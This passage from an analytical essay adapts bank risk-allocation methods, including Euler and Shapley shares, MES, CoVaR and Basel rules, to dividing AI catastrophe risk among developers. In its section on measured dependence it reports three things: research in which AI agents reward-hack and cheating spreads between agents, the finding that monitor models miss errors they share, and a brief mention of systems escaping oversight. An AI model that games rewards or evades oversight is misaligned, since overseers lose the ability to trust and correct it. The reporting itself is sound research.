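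These sum to 9.0 million instead of 8 million, because smoothed contributions don't necessarily add up to the total. Multiplying both by the same factor, as Tasche does, gives 6.7 million and 1.3 million. With a bandwidth of 1 million, the rescaled contributions are 9.8 million and minus 1.8 million, so the choice of bandwidth determines whether the share desk is charged capital or receives a credit. A larger sample would reduce the problem, but a bank that relies on a few hundred days of past prices doesn't have one.

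Koike, Saporito and Targino (2020), in *Avoiding zero probability events when computing Value at Risk contributions*, remove the need for a bandwidth by rewriting each VaR contribution as a ratio of averages over events with positive probability. In their experiments, this gave less bias and variance than standard simulation.

### Making rare losses common in the simulation

Importance sampling makes bad years more frequent in the simulation and then reduces their weight to compensate. The two independent loans from earlier each fail with probability 4%, so both fail in 0.16% of years. If a bank simulates each loan with a 50% chance of failure instead, both fail in about a quarter of the runs. The bank then gives each of those runs a weight of $(0.04/0.5)^2$, or 0.0064. A quarter of 0.0064 is 0.16%, the correct probability, and the bank has many more joint failures to base its estimate on.

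Glasserman applies this to a portfolio in which each borrower's default depends partly on shared economic conditions and partly on the borrower's own luck. The steps are as follows:

1. Find the least unlikely economic conditions that would produce a loss of the target size, and centre the simulated conditions there.
2. Draw a set of conditions and calculate each borrower's probability of default under them.
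3. Multiply each borrower's odds of default by $e^{\theta c}$, where $c$ is the amount the bank would lose, and choose $\theta$ so that the expected loss equals the target. Larger loans therefore get a larger adjustment. For ES, skip this step if the expected loss is already above the target.
4. Draw the defaults and add up the losses.
5. Weight the run by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.
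6. Average each borrower's loss, with these weights, over the runs that hit the target exactly (for VaR) or reach it (for ES).

Glasserman tested importance sampling on 100 borrowers, each with a 1% chance of default. They were in five groups of 20, with possible losses per borrower of 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. When defaults were independent, the 99.9% VaR was roughly 80, and the chance of losing exactly 80 was about 0.03%, so only about 75 of 250,000 ordinary simulation runs would be usable for estimating VaR contributions. Borrowers in the same group should have equal contributions, and this was clear from the importance sampling estimates but not at all clear from the ordinary ones.

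In a second test, the borrowers shared one economic factor and the target loss was 100. Importance sampling reduced the variance of the VaR contributions about twentyfold on average, as much as running the ordinary simulation 20 times as long. In a more complex portfolio, a refined version of the method suggested that a typical extreme loss came from a crisis in only one of the two groups with the largest loans.

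Holden's results are less encouraging. His portfolio has 90 assets in three groups of 30 identical ones, so any differences in estimated contributions within a group are estimation error. A million ordinary simulations and importance sampling gave similar totals for 99% VaR, 6.33 and 6.38. But the estimated contributions of assets in the first group averaged 0.038 with a standard deviation of 0.018, almost half the average.

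Holden also tried Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which builds each scenario by altering the previous one. Each step changes one asset's loss and adjusts another's to keep the total at VaR, so every scenario is usable. The method then accepts or rejects the change according to how plausible it is. From the number of usable scenarios, Holden estimated that importance sampling could improve on ordinary simulation tenfold and MCMC a hundredfold.

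The measured errors do not show such gains. For the first group, the standard deviation was 0.016 with importance sampling and 0.027 with MCMC, although the MCMC run used only 100,000 scenarios. Holden did not tune either method, so better results may be possible. *Estimation of Risk Contributions with MCMC* (2017) proposed a similar approach because its authors knew of no stable estimator of VaR contributions for general risk models.

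Banks can overcome much of this difficulty with faster computers and better algorithms. A Delft thesis by van Hattem (2025) found that importance sampling made it feasible to compute the total risk, measured as 99.9% VaR, of a realistic, concentrated loan portfolio. Knowing whether the model is right is harder. Glasserman takes the default probabilities as known from credit ratings or market prices, and Holden assumes that the bank knows how the assets' returns vary together. If those assumptions are wrong, the estimate will be wrong too, however precisely importance sampling computes it.

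### Losses that coincide mainly in a crisis

The assumption most likely to matter for a catastrophe concerns tail dependence, the tendency of extreme losses in different parts to happen together. A common measure is the limit

$$\lambda = \lim_{u \to 1} P\bigl(L_2 > \mathrm{VaR}_u(L_2) \mid L_1 > \mathrm{VaR}_u(L_1)\bigr),$$

which is the chance that one line has an extreme loss when another does, as the losses in question become ever rarer.

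Glasserman's method uses a Gaussian copula, which links the borrowers through normally distributed variables. In such a model, $\lambda$ is zero for any correlation below 1. With a correlation of 0.5, when one line has a loss beyond its 99% VaR, the other does too in 12.9% of cases. At the 99.9% level, this falls to 5.4%. If the losses instead follow a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution, the figure levels off at about 25% as the threshold rises. Both models have the same correlation, but at the 99.9% level their estimates of how often extreme losses coincide differ about fivefold.

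A bank may be unable to tell from its data which model is right. Suppose two lines have independent, normally distributed losses with a standard deviation of 1, except that in one year in a thousand both lose 5. Their correlation is only 0.024. Under a Gaussian model with the same correlation and standard deviations, the chance that both lose more than 4 is a few in a billion, but the true chance is one in a thousand. A century of data would probably not reveal the mistake, because the chance of a joint crisis in that time is under 10%, and a correlation estimated from 100 years of data is typically off by about 0.1.

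de Haan (2012), in *Estimation of the marginal expected shortfall*, states the general difficulty. For an event with a probability below $1/n$, $n$ observations are too few to estimate it directly, so a statistician has to extrapolate. Standard models are a poor basis for this because people choose them to fit the centre of the data. Replacing VaR with ES does not remove the difficulty either, since Yamai and Yoshiba examined tail dependence in a separate study of market stress and found that both measures may disregard it.

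### Where bank regulators stopped relying on internal models

Bank regulators faced this problem in operational risk, which includes fraud, computer failures and lawsuits. Under the Basel II agreement of 2004, banks could calculate their operational risk capital with their own models. The capital had to cover all but the worst year in a thousand, yet a bank needed only five years of its own loss data, or three when it first adopted the method. Banks supplemented their data with other banks' losses and with scenarios from their staff.

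In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed withdrawing these models, and it confirmed the decision in 2017. It objected that the models were too complex and that their results were hard to compare because banks' practices varied so widely. This had weakened confidence in capital ratios.

The replacement is a formula based mainly on income, which regulators chose because they could check the result, although it is less sensitive to risk. The capital charge is 12% of the first 1 billion euros of a measure called the business indicator, 15% of the next 29 billion and 18% of anything above that. A bank with an indicator of 2 billion has a charge of 270 million. A multiplier can reflect the bank's losses over the previous ten years, but national regulators may set it to 1. The EU, which has applied the formula since January 2025, has set it to 1, and the UK has done the same for rules that start in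 January 2027. With the multiplier at 1, two banks with the same indicator have the same charge, even if one has much better controls.

Elsewhere, they limited internal models but didn't abolish them. For loans to large companies and other banks, a bank may still estimate the probability of default but not the loss if a default happens, because such borrowers default too rarely for reliable estimates. The estimated probability of default for a company also can't be below 0.05%. The EU is phasing in the floor on modelled risk, which is 55% in 2026 and reaches 72.5% in 2030.

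Under the new trading rules, a bank can include a source of market risk in its main model only if it has enough real prices for it. One way to meet this test is to have at least 24 prices in a year, with at least four in every 90-day period. If there are too few prices, the bank must calculate a separate capital charge from a stress scenario. A model of AI catastrophe would have no comparable observations.

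### What years without a catastrophe can prove

An absence of catastrophes is still evidence, but it is weak. If the yearly probability is $p$ and the years are independent, the chance of $n$ years without a catastrophe is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing at this level of confidence that the yearly probability is no higher than 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. Four years without one, roughly the time since ChatGPT's release, give an upper bound of 53%. A regulator would need 30,000 years of data to show that two developers' systems fail together no more than once in 10,000 years.

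The formula also assumes that the risk stays the same, but developers replace their models every few months. A regulator cannot count ten developers operating for one year as ten years of evidence if their models might share a flaw. Any record that people can consult will contain zero human extinctions, because no one would be left to consult it after one.

Smaller incidents are more common, and insurers often extrapolate from moderate losses to extreme ones. Suppose AI systems caused ten incidents a year that cost over 10 million dollars each, and that the losses followed a Pareto distribution. With data on 25 such incidents, a statistician might estimate the tail index at 1.25, with a standard error of 0.25. If the true index is 1.0, a loss above 10 billion dollars has about a 1% chance of happening each year. If it is 1.5, the chance is about 0.03%. Both values are one standard error from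 the estimate, but the resulting chances differ more than thirtyfold.

Even that range depends on the assumption that a catastrophe is a larger version of an ordinary incident. This may be reasonable for cybercrime, where the same kind of attack can hit one company or thousands. It is much less reasonable for loss of control, because a system that can escape its developer's oversight may behave in ways that weaker systems never did.

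### Experts and risk models

Without a usable record, regulators would have to rely on judgement. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone who had been highly accurate on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, did little to reduce the disagreement between the two groups.

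Small changes in a question's wording can matter too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. The median estimate was 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. In a different group, the median was 10% for the same outcome caused specifically by humans' inability to control AI. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so at least one of these medians is a poor guide to the probability.

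Allocation requires even harder judgements. Fully describing which of five developers might cause a catastrophe in the same year takes 31 separate probabilities. The 272 surveyed experts judged risks one at a time, so their answers reveal little about the probability of several occurring together. A better survey would include conditional questions, such as how likely a second developer's system is to escape control if the first one's does. But experts have no record of such events to check their answers against.

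Quantitative risk models break the judgement into smaller pieces. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks. Each divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. Human experts, and language models simulating experts, translated scores on hacking tests into these quantities. A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates and their uncertainty.

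This approach could supply something close to an Euler contribution, because a regulator could raise one model's test score slightly and calculate how much the expected harm changes. It works best for attacks that resemble those criminals already make, since investigators can compare the predictions with real incidents. But separate attack models do not provide the probability that several developers' systems fail together. Someone would still have to specify how those failures depend on one another, and choosing a Gaussian copula for convenience might rule out most joint disasters by assumption.

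### Measured dependence between AI systems

Researchers have begun to measure how similarly AI systems fail. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

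Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities improve. A model used as a safeguard to check another's work may therefore miss errors it would have made itself.

Failures can also spread from one system to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after a teammate cheated, went unpunished and had its result accepted. Rejecting the teammate's result did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

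These results are good evidence against treating AI systems as independent, but they don't provide a joint probability of catastrophe. Wrong answers on a test are common, and the example of the two lines with a correlation of 0.024 shows that correlation in ordinary outcomes may be a poor guide to extreme ones. An estimate based on shared test errors could be too high, because models that make the same mistakes in chemistry might have different dangerous flaws. It could also be too low, because models with few errors in common might share a weakness that appears only when they gain unusual power. Vaid's experiments measure how agents respond once another agent has cheated. A regulator would also need to know how often the first serious failure happens outside an experiment, and whether anyone would stop it from spreading.

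Using the 60% figure anyway would change the results considerably. Suppose two developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If these events are independent, the total risk is 1.99%, each with-and-without contribution is 0.99 percentage points and each Shapley share is 0.995 points. If each developer instead has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year when the other does, the total falls to 1.4%, each with-and-without contribution falls to 0.4 points and each Shapley share falls to 0.7 points. The Shapley shares are less sensitive to the unknown dependence because they can range only from 0.5 to 1 point, while the with-and-without contributions can range from 0 to 1 point.

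If a regulator's estimates doubled every developer's risk, the probabilities would be wrong but the percentages would be almost unchanged. An error about dependence between developers could change the percentages. If a third developer also has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and all three are independent, Shapley allocation gives each a third of the total. If the first two always fail together and the third remains independent, the third developer's share rises to half. To choose between a third and a half, the regulator would need to know how often the first two would cause a catastrophe in the same year. Test scores and experiments on cheating cannot provide that number.

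## Whether shares can be assigned to separate firms

Even if a regulator had that number and could give each developer a share, someone would have to decide what each developer must do about its share. A bank's head office can give orders to its desks, but financial supervisors have a harder task when they divide risk among separate banks. AI developers are more like separate banks than like desks.

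### What a share does inside a bank

Inside a bank, a share of capital becomes a charge or a limit. Line A of the example bank has 197.8 million euros of Euler capital, measured by ES. If head office charges 10% a year for capital, A owes 19.8 million, which is 2.8 million more than its expected profit. Its managers must raise prices, drop their least profitable business or persuade head office to accept a lower return. Head office could instead limit A's contribution to 180 million, which A could meet by cutting all its positions by about 7.5%.

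Both methods work because one board is responsible for the whole bank. The board chooses the total, sees every position, settles disputes about the calculations and can close a business line that repeatedly exceeds its limit. The bank also holds real capital. Charging each line for its share of that capital discourages risk, and the capital covers losses that still occur, whichever line makes them.

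### Separate banks in one financial system

If A, B and C were three separate banks, their combined ES would still be 359.1 million and A's Euler contribution would still be 197.8 million, but A could no longer draw on the other two banks' capital. A's stand-alone ES is 233.8 million, so a supervisor who required only 197.8 million would leave A with too little capital to meet the same standard by itself. For separate banks, a supervisor can therefore safely use a share of the system's risk only as an addition to the ordinary capital requirement.

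Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring Systemic Risk*, apply the Euler rule to a whole banking system. Let $r_i$ be the return of bank $i$, $y_i$ its weight in the system and $R = \sum_i y_i r_i$ the system's return. The derivative of the system's ES with respect to a bank's weight is

$$\mathrm{MES}_i = -E[r_i \mid R \le -\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha].$$

A bank's marginal expected shortfall (MES) is its average percentage loss when the whole system is doing badly. Multiplying each bank's MES by its weight in the system gives contributions that add up to the system's expected shortfall.

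Marginal expected shortfall (MES) is easy to estimate from share prices. Acharya and colleagues took the worst 5% of days for the stock market in a year, about 12 or 13 days, and averaged each firm's return on those days. They extrapolated from these moderately bad days to a crisis by assuming that extreme losses follow a power law. With a tail exponent of 3, for example, a loss 100 times rarer is about 4.6 times as large, so a bank that loses 3% on a bad day would lose about 14% in the rarer event.

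Acharya and colleagues also show how a regulator could turn a share into a tax. In their model, a crisis begins when the banks' total capital falls below a set fraction of their total assets. A bank's systemic expected shortfall (SES) is the average amount by which its own capital would fall short of that fraction in a crisis. These shortfalls add up to the system's shortfall, and they still add up if two banks merge. The best tax on bank $i$ is

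$$\tau_i = \frac{\alpha_i g}{c}\,P(\text{default}_i)\,\mathrm{ES}_i + \frac{e}{c}\,P(\text{crisis})\,\mathrm{SES}_i + \tau_0.$$

The first term covers creditors whom the government has promised to repay. In it, $\alpha_i$ is the guaranteed fraction of the bank's debt, $g$ is the cost of public money, $c$ is the cost of bank capital, and $\mathrm{ES}_i$ is the bank's average shortfall if it defaults. The second term covers harm to the wider economy, where $e$ is the damage per euro of missing capital. The last term is a lump sum that brings total tax revenue to the amount the regulator wants.

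Suppose a bank has 100 billion euros of assets and needs capital of 8 billion, but would have only 5 billion in a crisis, so its SES is 3 billion. If a crisis has a 2% chance each year, each missing euro causes 2 euros of damage and $c$ is 1, the second term is 120 million euros a year. The regulator needs to know the probability of a crisis and the bank's expected losses in one, but not how profitable the bank's investments are.

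### Shapley shares and CoVaR

Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009), in *The systemic importance of financial institutions*, used Shapley allocation for the same task. They treated a system as a portfolio of banks, each with a size, a probability of default and an exposure to a shared economic factor. They simulated defaults to find the expected shortfall of every group of banks. With 20 banks there are about a million groups, but a supervisor can simulate them all from one model of defaults.

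A bank's share rose faster than its size, because big banks play a larger part in the worst outcomes. In one hypothetical system, a big bank was 5.6 times as large as a small one but had about 18 times its share. When 10 of 20 otherwise identical banks became much more exposed to the shared factor, their combined share also rose, from 44% to 60%. AI developers might need this kind of charge for correlation, but it relies on a measure that accounts for how much worse joint failures are than single ones.

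The measure known as CoVaR reverses the question that MES asks. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016), in *CoVaR*, compare the financial system's VaR when one bank is in distress with its VaR when that bank is in its normal state. For normally distributed losses, Löffler and Raupach (2015), in *Pitfalls in the use of systemic risk measures*, show that the difference is

$$\Delta\mathrm{CoVaR}_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L_i, L)}{\sigma(L_i)}\,z_\alpha.$$

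The only change from the Euler contribution to VaR is in the denominator, which holds the bank's own standard deviation instead of the system's. If A, B and C are separate banks, the results are as follows, leaving out the common factor $z_\alpha$:

| Bank | Euler share (millions) | Shapley share | ΔCoVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.6 | 76.8 | 130.0 |
| B | 35.2 | 36.4 | 90.0 |
| C | 33.8 | 40.4 | 65.0 |
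| Sum | 153.6 | 153.6 | 285.0 |

The ΔCoVaR figures add up to nearly twice the total because A and B tend to have bad years together, and the same bad years count towards the figures for both. CoVaR may still help a supervisor decide which bank to watch, but it cannot be used to divide a total.

### How the measures ranked banks in the financial crisis

Acharya and colleagues calculated MES for 102 large US financial firms using data from the year to June 2007, then compared it with the firms' share-price losses from July 2007 to December 2008. Firms with a higher MES tended to lose more, while the firms' own volatility and stand-alone ES explained almost none of the variation in losses. But leverage, the ratio of a firm's assets to the market value of its shares, explained about four times as much as MES did.

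| Firm | Rank by MES | Leverage | Rank by MES and leverage combined | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns | 3 | 25.6 | 1 | Rescue merger |
| Freddie Mac | 61 | 21 | 2 | Government control |
| Countrywide | 24 | 10.4 | 6 | Collapse or near-collapse |
| CB Richard Ellis | 5 | 1.6 | 24 | Survival |

The combined ranking had the benefit of hindsight, because Acharya and colleagues chose the weights on MES and leverage by fitting them to losses in the crisis itself. A supervisor using MES alone in June 2007 would have ranked CB Richard Ellis, a property company, as a greater concern than Freddie Mac.

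A second test compared MES with the results of the government's stress tests of early 2009, in which supervisors told 10 of the 19 largest banks to raise a total of 74.6 billion dollars. MES measured over the year to March 2009, in the middle of the crisis, had a correlation of about 0.6 with the banks' shortfalls relative to their capital. The relationship was much weaker when MES was measured with data from before Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008.

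The choice of market also mattered. Acharya and colleagues ranked 40 of the firms by MES calculated from the cost of insuring their debt, and this ranking had a correlation of only 23% with the one based on share prices. Adrian and Brunnermeier report that their forward-looking measure, calculated at the end of 2006, would have predicted more than a third of the CoVaR that emerged during the crisis. These results justify using market measures as warnings, but they are a weaker basis for requiring one bank to hold a billion euros more capital than another.

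### How a riskier bank can earn a lower score

Löffler and Raupach asked whether the measures would give banks sensible incentives even with perfect data. In one example, a bank belongs to a system of 50 equally large banks and has half the average exposure to the shared factor. When it raises the volatility of its own risks from 15% to 25% a year, the system becomes slightly riskier, but the bank's ΔCoVaR falls by 30.4%. This happens because its large losses now come more from its own risks, so they are a weaker sign of trouble elsewhere.

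In another example, large losses at one bank spread to the other 49. ΔCoVaR gave the infected banks a higher score than the bank that infected them, so a regulator using it to find the source would pick the wrong banks. Löffler and Raupach add that a regulator might not always want to charge the source, since making the other banks more resilient could be cheaper.

MES behaved better in most of the tests. Its main failure in the normal case involved a very large bank, with 45% of the system and high separate risks. When this bank took on more shared risk, its own MES rose, but its rivals' MES rose by a greater percentage. Banks with that large a share are rare except in small countries, but a dominant firm would be much less unusual in an industry with only a few leading developers.

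Drehmann and Tarashev (2011), in *Measuring the systemic importance of interconnected banks*, also found that different measures of a bank's importance can disagree substantially. A bank facing a large surcharge would have good reason to ask why the supervisor chose the measure that rated its importance highest.

### Why surcharges on the largest banks use a scorecard

The extra capital requirements for globally important banks use none of these formulas. The Basel Committee scores each bank in five equally weighted categories: size, cross-border activity, connections with other financial firms, complexity, and how hard its services would be to replace. A bank's score on each indicator within a category is its percentage of the total for a sample of large banks. Supervisors sort the overall scores into bands, with surcharges from 1% to 3.5% of risk-weighted assets. A bank with an average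 score of 2.5% falls into the 1.5% band. If it has 500 billion euros of risk-weighted assets, it needs another 7.5 billion euros of capital.

The Basel Committee considered this method simpler and more robust than the available models. Supervisors can check the figures against a bank's accounts, even if the bank has no traded shares. Tarashev and colleagues describe another problem with market prices, which is that they tend to be especially high while risks are building up. They also suggest grouping banks into bands, because no one can estimate a systemic share precisely.

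The scorecard measures how much damage a bank's failure could do, but not how likely the failure is. Tarashev and colleagues applied their method to 20 real institutions and found that one of the smallest had the fourth-largest share because its probability of default was high. A scorecard dominated by size and activity would probably miss that institution.

In *Pitfalls in Systemic-Risk Scoring*, Benoit, Hurlin and Pérignon examined data on 119 banks and concluded that the scorecard method severely distorts how much capital each bank must hold. A bank's score depends partly on things it cannot control, such as exchange rates. Suppose an American bank has 4% of the global total for one indicator, and half of that total is in dollars. If the dollar rises by 10% against the euro, the bank's share rises to 4.19% without any change in its business.

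The surcharges also do not divide a total, because no authority has decided how much systemic risk the world will accept and then shared it out among the banks. Supervisors have had decades of accounts, daily market prices and several crises to work with, and they still chose to rank banks roughly rather than assign each one a share of a total.

### Who could set a total for AI

The European Commission is the nearest thing to a supervisor of AI developers. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents and other information, appoint independent experts and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also require a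 company to reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The Commission could use these powers to collect some of the data that an allocation needs. It could ask several developers about their training methods, safeguards and suppliers, and look for flaws they might share. But the Act requires each company to manage the risks of its own models. It does not set a limit for the industry or authorise the Commission to divide one among companies.

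The powers also do not cover some important systems. According to Mehta, models built purely for a company's internal use remain largely outside any formal regime. Mehta also reports that in the United States, neither the agency that runs export controls nor the government's AI testing centre has a mandate to require reports of AI incidents.

Tarashev and colleagues point out that a bank supervisor has to decide which firms and countries belong to the system before it can measure any firm's contribution. For AI, a European total that left out models available only in America or China would omit risks that could still reach Europe. If a developer withdrew from the European market but kept building elsewhere, its share of the European total could fall to zero while the danger to Europeans hardly changed.

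Bank supervisors deal with this by agreeing on common standards in Basel, which national authorities then apply. Mehta proposes a similar arrangement for AI, with a coordinator in each major jurisdiction and a common format for reports. To agree on a total, governments would also have to accept the same estimate of the danger and the same limit. Even established regimes can change with politics. The American council that designates systemically important financial firms tightened its framework in 2023, and a 2026 proposal would partly reverse this.

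### What a developer would have to do

A trading desk that exceeds its limit can often sell bonds the same afternoon, but an AI developer cannot release 7.5% less of a model or recall one that people have already downloaded. It could restrict access, add safeguards, delay a release or replace a dangerous training method, but none of these would change its risk by a predictable percentage.

A developer's share could also change while the total stays the same. In the earlier example of three developers whose training method has a hidden flaw, the total is 1.394% and each Shapley share is 0.465%. Suppose one developer replaces the method. The other two still have the flaw, so the total remains 1.394%, but the first developer's share falls to about 0.199% and the others' shares rise to 0.598% each. If every developer had a limit of 0.5%, the other two would now exceed it without having changed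 anything.

A bank's board would order all three units to replace the method, leaving only their separate risks of 0.2% each, or 0.6% in total. A regulator without that power could charge developers according to their Shapley shares. If it valued the catastrophe at 1 trillion dollars, the careful developer could reduce its annual charge from 4.65 billion to about 1.99 billion dollars by replacing the method. Under a with-and-without charge, it would save nothing, because the flaw would remain whether it operated or not.

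This is a better argument for full allocation than the need to raise a particular sum. Acharya and colleagues' tax meets its revenue target with a lump sum, which does not affect anyone's decisions. When three developers have independent risks of 1%, the Euler-style charges on a trillion-dollar catastrophe raise $29.4 billion, slightly less than the expected damage of $29.7 billion. A flat fee of $0.1 billion each would close the gap. If the developers shared a flaw, a flat fee could still raise the missing money, but it would give no developer a reason to remove the flaw.

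### What could take the place of capital

Money could, in principle, cover some losses from AI. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate fund, and the developer pays them a high annual return. If a defined disaster occurs, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. An independent safety index would set part of the return, so a more dangerous developer would pay more.

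The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and an annual payment of 10% to 14% of the fund. If five leading developers each paid about 10 million dollars a year, they could support a fund of roughly 350 to 500 million dollars. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites estimates of 125 billion dollars for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and 16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. A fund of 500 million would cover 0.4% of the hurricane damage and 0.003% of the pandemic cost. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between 3 and 5 billion dollars within years, which would still be small compared with either loss.

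The fund could pay out when total losses from AI across the industry pass a set level. No one would then need to prove which developer was responsible, but each developer would have less reason to be careful, since its rivals would share the cost of its mistakes. The safety index could restore some of that incentive, but it would have to measure each developer's risk separately, which brings back much of the original problem.

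Investors would also price only the risk of losing their own money. They would lose the same stake in a disaster that did $1 billion of damage as in one that did $10 trillion, and after human extinction nobody would be left to collect payment. If investors demanded a high return on the bonds, that could be a useful warning, but a low return would not show that the worst outcomes were unlikely.

For irreversible harm, any substitute for capital has to work before the harm occurs. Mehta's buffers of testing and restrictions do this, but one company's buffer does little for a rival's model. Research may help rivals too. Friedman notes that many companies can use the same tool for detecting or preventing dangerous behaviour, and that its inventor may struggle to profit from it. A regulator could spend the proceeds of a charge on such tools, so the money would be useful even if no one could use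 it as compensation.

### Making developers pay for one another's disasters

Friedman proposes that if a leading AI company caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other leading companies would have to cover the rest in proportion to their riskiness. Friedman models this on the guaranty associations that American states use to pay policyholders when an insurer fails. Friedman argues that developers would then watch one another more closely, agree on safety standards and share safety tools. The law could exempt such agreements from antitrust rules.

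Suppose four developers each have a 1% yearly chance of causing 600 billion dollars of damage, and each can pay at most 200 billion. Today, each developer would expect to pay 2 billion a year, although the expected damage from its systems is 6 billion. If the other three split the remaining 400 billion equally, each developer would also expect to pay about 4 billion a year for its rivals' disasters, and the industry as a whole would bear the full expected cost of the damage it causes.

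Each developer might still lack a strong enough reason to reduce its own risk. A developer that halved its chance of a catastrophe would prevent 3 billion dollars of expected damage a year. It would save 1 billion itself, as it would without the scheme, and its rivals would save the other 2 billion. The rivals would have a good reason to press it to be careful, or even to pay for its safeguards, but they would need to know how dangerous its models were. Williams and colleagues found that companies have little ability to judge this from outside.

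The riskiness formula could help if it reflected the developer's halved risk. The developer's part of any rival's unpaid bill would then fall from a third to a fifth, saving it another 1.6 billion a year. Its total saving would be 2.6 billion, close to the 3 billion benefit to society. But Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from inputs such as computing power, the number of parameters in a model and revenue from AI. None of these would fall if a developer made the same model safer, so the extra saving would disappear. A formula that rewarded safety would need something like the risk shares that regulators cannot yet calculate.

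Pooling also helps least when developers fail together. If one of the four caused a disaster, the group's 800 billion dollars would cover the 600 billion of damage. If a shared flaw caused all four to fail, the damage would be 2.4 trillion and victims would receive a third of it, the same share as without the scheme. Victims could receive even less, since much of a developer's ability to pay depends on its share price, and investors would probably sell AI shares after a catastrophe.

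Friedman considers the danger that companies would become more careless because others would share the cost. The simplest protection is to make the responsible company pay everything it can before the others pay anything. This could destroy a company whose safety research was valuable, so Friedman also discusses a fixed financial trigger, exceptions, and requiring the company to repay the others over time. Some carelessness might remain, but a company's rivals would then have even more reason to watch it.

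Under shared liability, a court would divide the bill after investigating an actual disaster, so no one would need to know beforehand how likely two developers were to fail in the same year. This is a clear advantage over an allocation in advance. The court would still have to find a developer liable first, and Friedman accepts that the scheme would do little if courts rarely did so. Shared liability is best suited to disasters that cost more than one company can pay but leave its rivals solvent and the courts working.
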